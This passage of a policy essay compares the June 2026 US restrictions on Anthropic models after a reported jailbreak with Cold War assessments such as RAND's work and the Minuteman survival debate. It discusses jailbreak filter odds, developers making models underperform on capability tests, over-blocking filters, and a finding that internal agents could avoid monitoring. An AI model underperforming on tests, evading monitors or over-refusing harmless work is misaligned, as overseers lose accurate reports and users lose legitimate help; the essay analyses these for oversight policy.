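| Keep both models available while Anthropic improves the filter | Closes the known jailbreak within days or weeks | Attackers could use it in the meantime |
| Suspend Fable 5 only | Stops the jailbreak at once | The public loses the model |
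| Remove suspect organizations from Mythos 5 | Deals with foreign access | Does nothing about the jailbreak |
| Require licenses for all foreign users of both models | Deals with both concerns | In practice everyone loses access, including people repairing software |
| Restrict every model that can do the same tasks | Stops attackers from switching models | Far more disruption, and no control over models already downloaded |

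The third option was available, since a source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. Officials may have compared these options in private. They could also argue that a suspension is a sensible precaution when the danger is unclear, because a government can reverse it within weeks but cannot undo a successful attack. That argument is stronger if officials say at the start what evidence would end the suspension.

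Officials apparently had no realistic condition in mind. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, they first insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many experts think no company can build. On June 26 the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring public access the next day.

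The model had not changed, but Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. The filter also blocked harmless requests for help with code more often. The company promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, as The Express Tribune's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026) reports.

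How much protection a 99 percent block rate gives depends on how often an attacker can try. If each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, 100 attempts have a 63 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>). Anthropic could ban the attacker's account before the hundredth attempt, and it reported that the few answers that got through were not detailed enough to help. Nobody has explained why 99 percent was enough. The figure was a judgment, like the 20 to 25 percent in assured destruction, but McNamara had published his standard and defended it before Congress.

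Critics of McNamara's Pentagon usually said it relied too much on numbers. In June 2026 the government had the opposite problem when it acted on one demonstration, with no public estimate of uplift or of what the withdrawal would cost.

### What happens when developers aim for the threshold?

The order also suggested a threshold for other companies. An administration official told Axios that no other model on the market had exceeded Mythos's level of capability, and that any future model that did would have to go through the government before release (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). The official did not say how the government would measure that level.

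Such a rule rewards developers for staying just below the line. Companies respond to thresholds in other fields. France, for example, imposes extra duties on firms with 50 or more employees, and economists have found unusually many firms with 49. An AI developer could respond by making its model safer, which is what the government wants. It could also make the model look weaker without making it much safer:

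- It could put less effort into elicitation, so that its own tests find less ability.
- It could train the model to do badly on the kinds of tasks in the test while leaving similar skills intact.
- It could release a model that scores just below the threshold and add better tools a month later.
- It could keep its strongest model for its own use, where a rule about releases would not apply.

Repeated testing can have the same effect without any dishonesty. In the earlier example of a 20-attempt test, a capable model had a 13 percent chance of scoring below the threshold by chance. If a developer tests five equally capable versions and submits the one with the lowest score, the probability rises to about 49 percent. The government could prevent this by running its own tests on the version the developer will release.

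A relative threshold creates other incentives. The Center for American Progress quotes a definition that covers models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of "today's most advanced models". If "today" moves forward with each new model, a company can avoid scrutiny by staying slightly behind the leader, even as its models become more dangerous every year. If the comparison stays fixed at 2026, ordinary models will eventually qualify, and the testers will have too many to examine closely.

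Measures of safeguards can become targets too. After June, a developer has good reason to fear a single embarrassing jailbreak and to block too much. Suppose users send a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. A filter that catches 99 percent of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the others will stop 99 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. Some of those 10,000 will come from people trying to repair their own software. A government that tracks only jailbreaks will not notice the wrongly blocked requests.

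The greatest danger may be that companies stop looking for problems. A critic quoted by Nolan warned that the order could make AI companies less open with the government. Amazon's researchers tested a model and reported what they found, and the product became unavailable within days. Companies that search harder find more jailbreaks, so punishing each discovery discourages them from searching and reporting. The number of reported jailbreaks could then fall without the models becoming any safer.

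Anthropic has proposed a more careful way to judge jailbreaks and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. It would score each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could find it. The first score would have been especially useful in June, because it measures uplift. But the companies are writing a standard for their own products and have not decided how to combine the scores. Averaging them could make a jailbreak that adds enormous ability look minor if it is narrow, hard to use and hard to find, much as good schools could make a dangerous hamlet look secure.

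The Vietnam measures suggest some ways to make a threshold harder to game. Testers can keep some tasks and their weights secret, as the designers of the 1970 hamlet system did. They can also compare the main score with a measure the developer has less reason to manipulate, as investigators compared bodies with captured weapons. If a model scores poorly on the official hacking test but customers use it to find serious flaws in their own software, the test has probably missed some of the model's hacking ability.

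## Who can check an assessment when the evidence is secret?

Most people who might find a mistake in a national-security assessment can't see the evidence behind it, and those who can see the evidence usually depend on whoever controls it. RAND's analysts saw the Air Force's secrets, but the Air Force paid for most of their work. Today's outside testers need developers' permission to examine unreleased AI models.

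### RAND and its sponsor

RAND's *Project AIR FORCE* (1996), a volume for the fiftieth anniversary of the original contract, reports that the Air Force let analysts see its operations, technology, intelligence and plans, and that RAND chose its own subjects as far as possible. It adds that RAND's founders wanted to protect its work from the Air Force's doctrine and lobbying.

RAND sometimes gave its sponsor unwelcome advice. Many officers disliked the air-base study, and in the 1970s RAND's analysts promoted pilotless aircraft to an Air Force run by pilots. Carl Builder, a longtime RAND analyst, writes in the volume that such clashes strained the relationship but never ended it. He also admits that people with radical ideas first had to get past skeptical colleagues and managers who worried about challenging clients. An anniversary volume is more likely to include the ideas that reached clients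 than the ones managers discouraged.

### Interviews with the Viet Cong

In 1964 RAND began interviewing prisoners and defectors from the Viet Cong, the communist-led guerrillas in South Vietnam. The first researchers, Joseph Zasloff and John Donnell, described a disciplined and committed enemy. Leon Gouré then took over the project and concluded that bombing was breaking the guerrillas' morale and that more of it would make them give up. His conclusion suited the Air Force and the officials who were expanding the air war. Gouré briefed military leaders, and his findings influenced American policy for several years.

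Prisoners and defectors are a poor sample for judging an army's morale. Suppose 10 percent of guerrillas are demoralized, and they are nine times as likely as the others to surrender or be captured. Half of the people interviewed will then be demoralized. An analyst could still use the interviews to follow changes in morale over time, but only if the ways people surrendered or came into American custody stayed much the same.

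Konrad Kellen, another RAND analyst, read the interviews and reached the opposite conclusion, that the enemy was nowhere near giving up. Other colleagues complained that Gouré picked the evidence that fitted his view. In October 1969 Kellen and five others at RAND, including Daniel Ellsberg, publicly called for the United States to withdraw from Vietnam.

Gouré may have believed everything he wrote, so none of this proves that he wrote what his sponsor wanted. But officials had two interpretations of similar evidence, and for years they preferred the convenient one. Almost nobody outside RAND and the government had access to the transcripts. Kellen did, so he could find Gouré's error and challenge it, but he had no power to correct the policy.

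### How many Minutemen would survive?

In March 1969 President Nixon proposed Safeguard, a system of radars and interceptor missiles that would first protect the Minuteman missile silos. His administration feared that the Soviet Union's very large SS-9 missiles could soon destroy most of the silos in a surprise attack.

George Rathjens of MIT, who had held senior posts in defense research and arms control, opposed Safeguard. He told the Senate that about a quarter of the Minutemen (250 in a force of 1,000) would survive even if the SS-9 force grew as fast as in the Pentagon's most worrying projections. Wohlstetter, who supported Safeguard, calculated that only about 5 percent (50 missiles) would survive.

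Wohlstetter attributed the gap to three of Rathjens's assumptions. He said that Rathjens had overestimated the silos' resistance to blast, assumed smaller Soviet warheads than the Pentagon expected, and not allowed for Soviet commanders replacing failed missiles with working ones.

A simple model shows how such assumptions can produce both figures. Suppose 500 Soviet missiles attack 1,000 silos and one missile in five fails. If *k* is the chance that an arriving warhead destroys its silo, and commanders can't replace failures, a silo with *n* warheads aimed at it survives with probability

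(1 − 0.8*k*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If commanders can see which missiles have failed and re-aim the rest, they can spread the working warheads evenly over the silos. The values of *k* below are invented to match the two published results.

| Silos | Warheads per missile | *k* | Commanders replace failures? | Minutemen surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Four small | 0.625 | No | 25% |
| Weaker | Four small | 0.75 | No | 16% |
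| Weaker | Three large | 0.94 | No | 15% |
| Weaker | Four small | 0.75 | Yes | 14% |
| Weaker | Three large | 0.94 | Yes | 5% |

Once the silos are assumed to be weaker, using larger warheads barely changes how many survive, and neither does re-aiming other missiles to replace those that fail. Making both changes together cuts the number of surviving silos by two-thirds. A large warhead destroys nearly any silo it reaches, so most silos survive only because a missile failed, and re-aiming removes that protection. A senator who asked about one assumption at a time could have concluded that neither mattered much.

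He also could not have looked up the right values in public, because the exact strength of the silos was classified.

Agreeing on a figure would still not have settled whether to build Safeguard. The United States had 656 missiles on submarines, which an attack on the silos would not damage. Critics also argued that the system's few large radars were easy targets, and that the Soviet Union could overwhelm the interceptors by adding warheads. Someone could accept Wohlstetter's 5 percent and still oppose Safeguard, or accept Rathjens's 25 percent and think that 250 surviving missiles were too few. In August, an amendment to stop deployment failed in the Senate on a 50 to 50 vote.

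### The 1971 inquiry

In November 1969 Wohlstetter asked the Operations Research Society of America, the analysts' professional body, to examine how experts had behaved in the debate. Rathjens and two other opponents of Safeguard, Jerome Wiesner and Steven Weinberg, declined to take part. The society's committee worked mostly from testimony and published letters. Its report, *Guidelines for the Practice of Operations Research* (1971), found errors and misleading claims mainly in the opponents' work and largely sided with Wohlstetter on the survival of the Minuteman missiles.

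Under the guidelines, analysts were expected to state their assumptions, document their work well enough for others to check it, and make clear when they were speaking as advocates. This is good advice, and the argument would have been more useful if both sides had published their full calculations at the start.

Rathjens and his colleagues objected that the inquiry missed the point, because they had been arguing about whether the country should build Safeguard. The biochemist Paul Doty, who had advised the government on arms control, made a similar criticism in 1972. The committee had examined a part of the debate that calculation could settle, but it had not judged whether the system would work or was worth the money.

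This objection is right about the decision, but a wrong number still mattered. Rathjens had offered his 25 percent figure as a reason to reject Safeguard, so someone needed to check it. The choice of what to check was a bigger problem. One side had requested the inquiry and the other had stayed away, so readers learned much more about one side's mistakes.

The Pentagon had also greatly overestimated the future Soviet force. The Soviet Union stopped at about 290 SS-9s and never deployed them with warheads that could each attack a separate silo, though later Soviet missiles had such warheads. Both men had calculated what would happen if the Pentagon's projections came true, which an inquiry in 1971 could not yet test. The Army opened its only Safeguard site in 1975 and shut it down within months.

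### What did the June restrictions stop?

On June 9, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the president's new order. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI was to continue testing models internally.

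In November an Associated Press story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026), went too far when it reported that the center had stopped publishing its research. The center's news list at NIST includes July assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, an item on a third, GLM-5.3, which came out in August, and a draft guide to measuring uplift, open for public comment until February 2027.

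All the model assessments on the list from 2025 and 2026 cover Chinese models, so the pause seems to have mainly affected reports on American models. But CAISI was not regularly publishing those before June either. The pause may therefore have blocked reports officials were planning, and outsiders can't tell how many.

The published reports may also have become less detailed. CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with named American models, such as GPT-5.2. Six days after CAISI released that assessment, it and its British counterpart compared Kimi K3 only with an unnamed group of American models. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, cited reports that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. In its AI plan, the administration had told CAISI to publish such findings "as appropriate", which gives officials wide discretion.

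The center has since been renamed CAISSI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it leads the government's unclassified evaluations of dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear officials could alter or bury findings to please the industry. Others think the connection could bring the center more attention and money. The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

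CAISI could use more influence. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the center appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government forced its withdrawal in June, but that the results had little effect on the decision. Officials can set aside a secret assessment without telling anyone why. If CAISI had published its results, officials would at least have had to explain what they knew that the testers did not.

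### The unpublished framework

The administration has also kept its voluntary testing framework secret and would not disclose who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). By September, a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking for its publication. Stan (2026) pointed out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the preview had gone to big companies and largely left out open-source developers.

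The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. It obtained 132 pages, but Marcus found that they revealed very little (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). The Information reported that Cairncross's office later withheld key documents despite a September agreement with the nonprofit.

### Evaluators inside the companies

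AI companies have given some outsiders more access. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, the nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI can complete, access much like an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto the reports. Anthropic's other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

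Such access can reveal problems that a test of the finished model would miss. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks examining how OpenAI monitored its internal AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the examination began. OpenAI has since started monitoring these runs for its most capable models.

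Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks, but bank examiners work for the government, and a bank cannot tell them to leave. METR's policy is not to take payment from developers for evaluations, so it is less dependent on their money than RAND was on the Air Force's. It still depends on developers for access, and an evaluator who expects to need access again has a reason to be tactful, even if nobody can veto the report.

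A redaction can also change what a report means. Suppose evaluators find that monitoring caught 95 percent of harmful actions in ordinary use but only 40 percent when an agent tried to hide them. If the company removed the second figure to avoid helping attackers, the report would be true but badly misleading. Evaluators could guard against this by stating how many passages the company removed and whether any of them would change the conclusion.

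### The case for secrecy

Some secrecy is justified. A report that explained how a model broke into a hospital network could help someone else do it. Companies would also be less willing to share an unreleased model if rivals could read about its strengths and weaknesses.

Publishing a test can also make it less reliable. The Associated Press contrasts AI testing with car safety, where the government shares its crash-test data with the public. Car makers know in advance which crashes to prepare for. In 2016 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety tested seven small SUVs that had earned good ratings in a crash on the driver's side. Only one protected the passenger equally well in a crash on the passenger's side. AI developers who knew the exact tasks in a hacking test could prepare for those tasks and little else.

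But this argument is weaker for a framework that the largest developers have already read. They can adjust their models to it, while small developers and outside experts can't check it for mistakes. The test questions may be secret even from the large companies, which would be sensible, but officials could publish the procedure without revealing the questions.

Budd (2026), a Republican senator, accepted that the NSA's expertise was needed but asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers and help businesses avoid insecure Chinese models. Review also helps the government catch its own errors. The 1950 bomber study reached officers at the Air University, who noticed that it considered only one strike. Fewer people can spot such an omission in a classified benchmark.

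The best arrangement depends on what the government is trying to hide, as the next table suggests.

| Material | Harm from publishing it now | What officials could publish anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | Developers prepare for them | The number, type and difficulty, and old questions once they are no longer in use |
| Working exploits | Attackers copy them | How many there were, with details after users install repairs |
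| Scores of unreleased models | Rivals learn about a product | The scores and their margins of error on the day of release |
| The capability threshold | Developers aim just below it | Which harms count, who decides, and how a company can appeal |
| Forecasts of attacks | Attackers may change their plans | A hash now and the forecast later |

### Four ways to check

People with security clearances can review what the public can't. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the standards for frontier models. These centers already have secure buildings and experienced staff, and they don't rely on money from AI developers. But they rely on the Defense Department, as does the NSA, whose director decides which models qualify. They would therefore not be independent of the agency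 whose work they were checking, much as RAND was not independent of the Air Force. Paying them through Congress or another department would help. So would giving the same evidence to two teams with different views, since Team B showed the risk of drawing a rival team from only one side.

The second remedy is to publish the assumptions. In August, a U.S. Senate letter (2026) asked the administration to explain its policy in an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary. The Pentagon could have done this in 1969 by keeping the true strength of the silos secret and publishing the number of surviving missiles for a range of strengths. Readers could then have seen whether the secret number mattered. But officials choose the range, and they may leave out a value that would embarrass them.

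Congress can also employ its own analysts. In 1984 its Office of Technology Assessment, founded in 1972, published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter on plans to stop missiles from space. Carter judged the prospect of a near-perfect defense too remote to be a basis for national policy. When the Pentagon asked the office to withdraw the paper, the office had outside experts review it and stood by it. Carter had access to classified information and did not work for the people whose plan he was judging, a combination that neither RAND nor METR has had. But the office depended on Congress, which closed it in 1995.

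A draft House bill described by Transformer would instead require leading AI companies to have a government-licensed auditor, though they would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. If companies can choose and pay their auditors, lenient auditors will probably get more work.

Scoring forecasts after the fact requires the least trust in the forecasters. Before a model's release, an agency could publish a hash of its written predictions, as Anthropic does for software flaws. When the agency released the text a year later, anyone could use the hash to confirm that it hadn't been changed. The agency would have to commit to every forecast in advance, because otherwise it could reveal only the ones that came true.

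Finding even a large error would take many forecasts. Suppose an agency repeatedly gives a 10 percent chance to events that actually have a 20 percent chance. After 20 independent forecasts, there is about a 21 percent chance that two or fewer of the events will have happened, which would make the agency look accurate. After 100 forecasts, the chance of ten or fewer is about 0.6 percent. Someone would have to keep consistent records for years, but CAISI had one director for four days in April 2026, and the next resigned in July.
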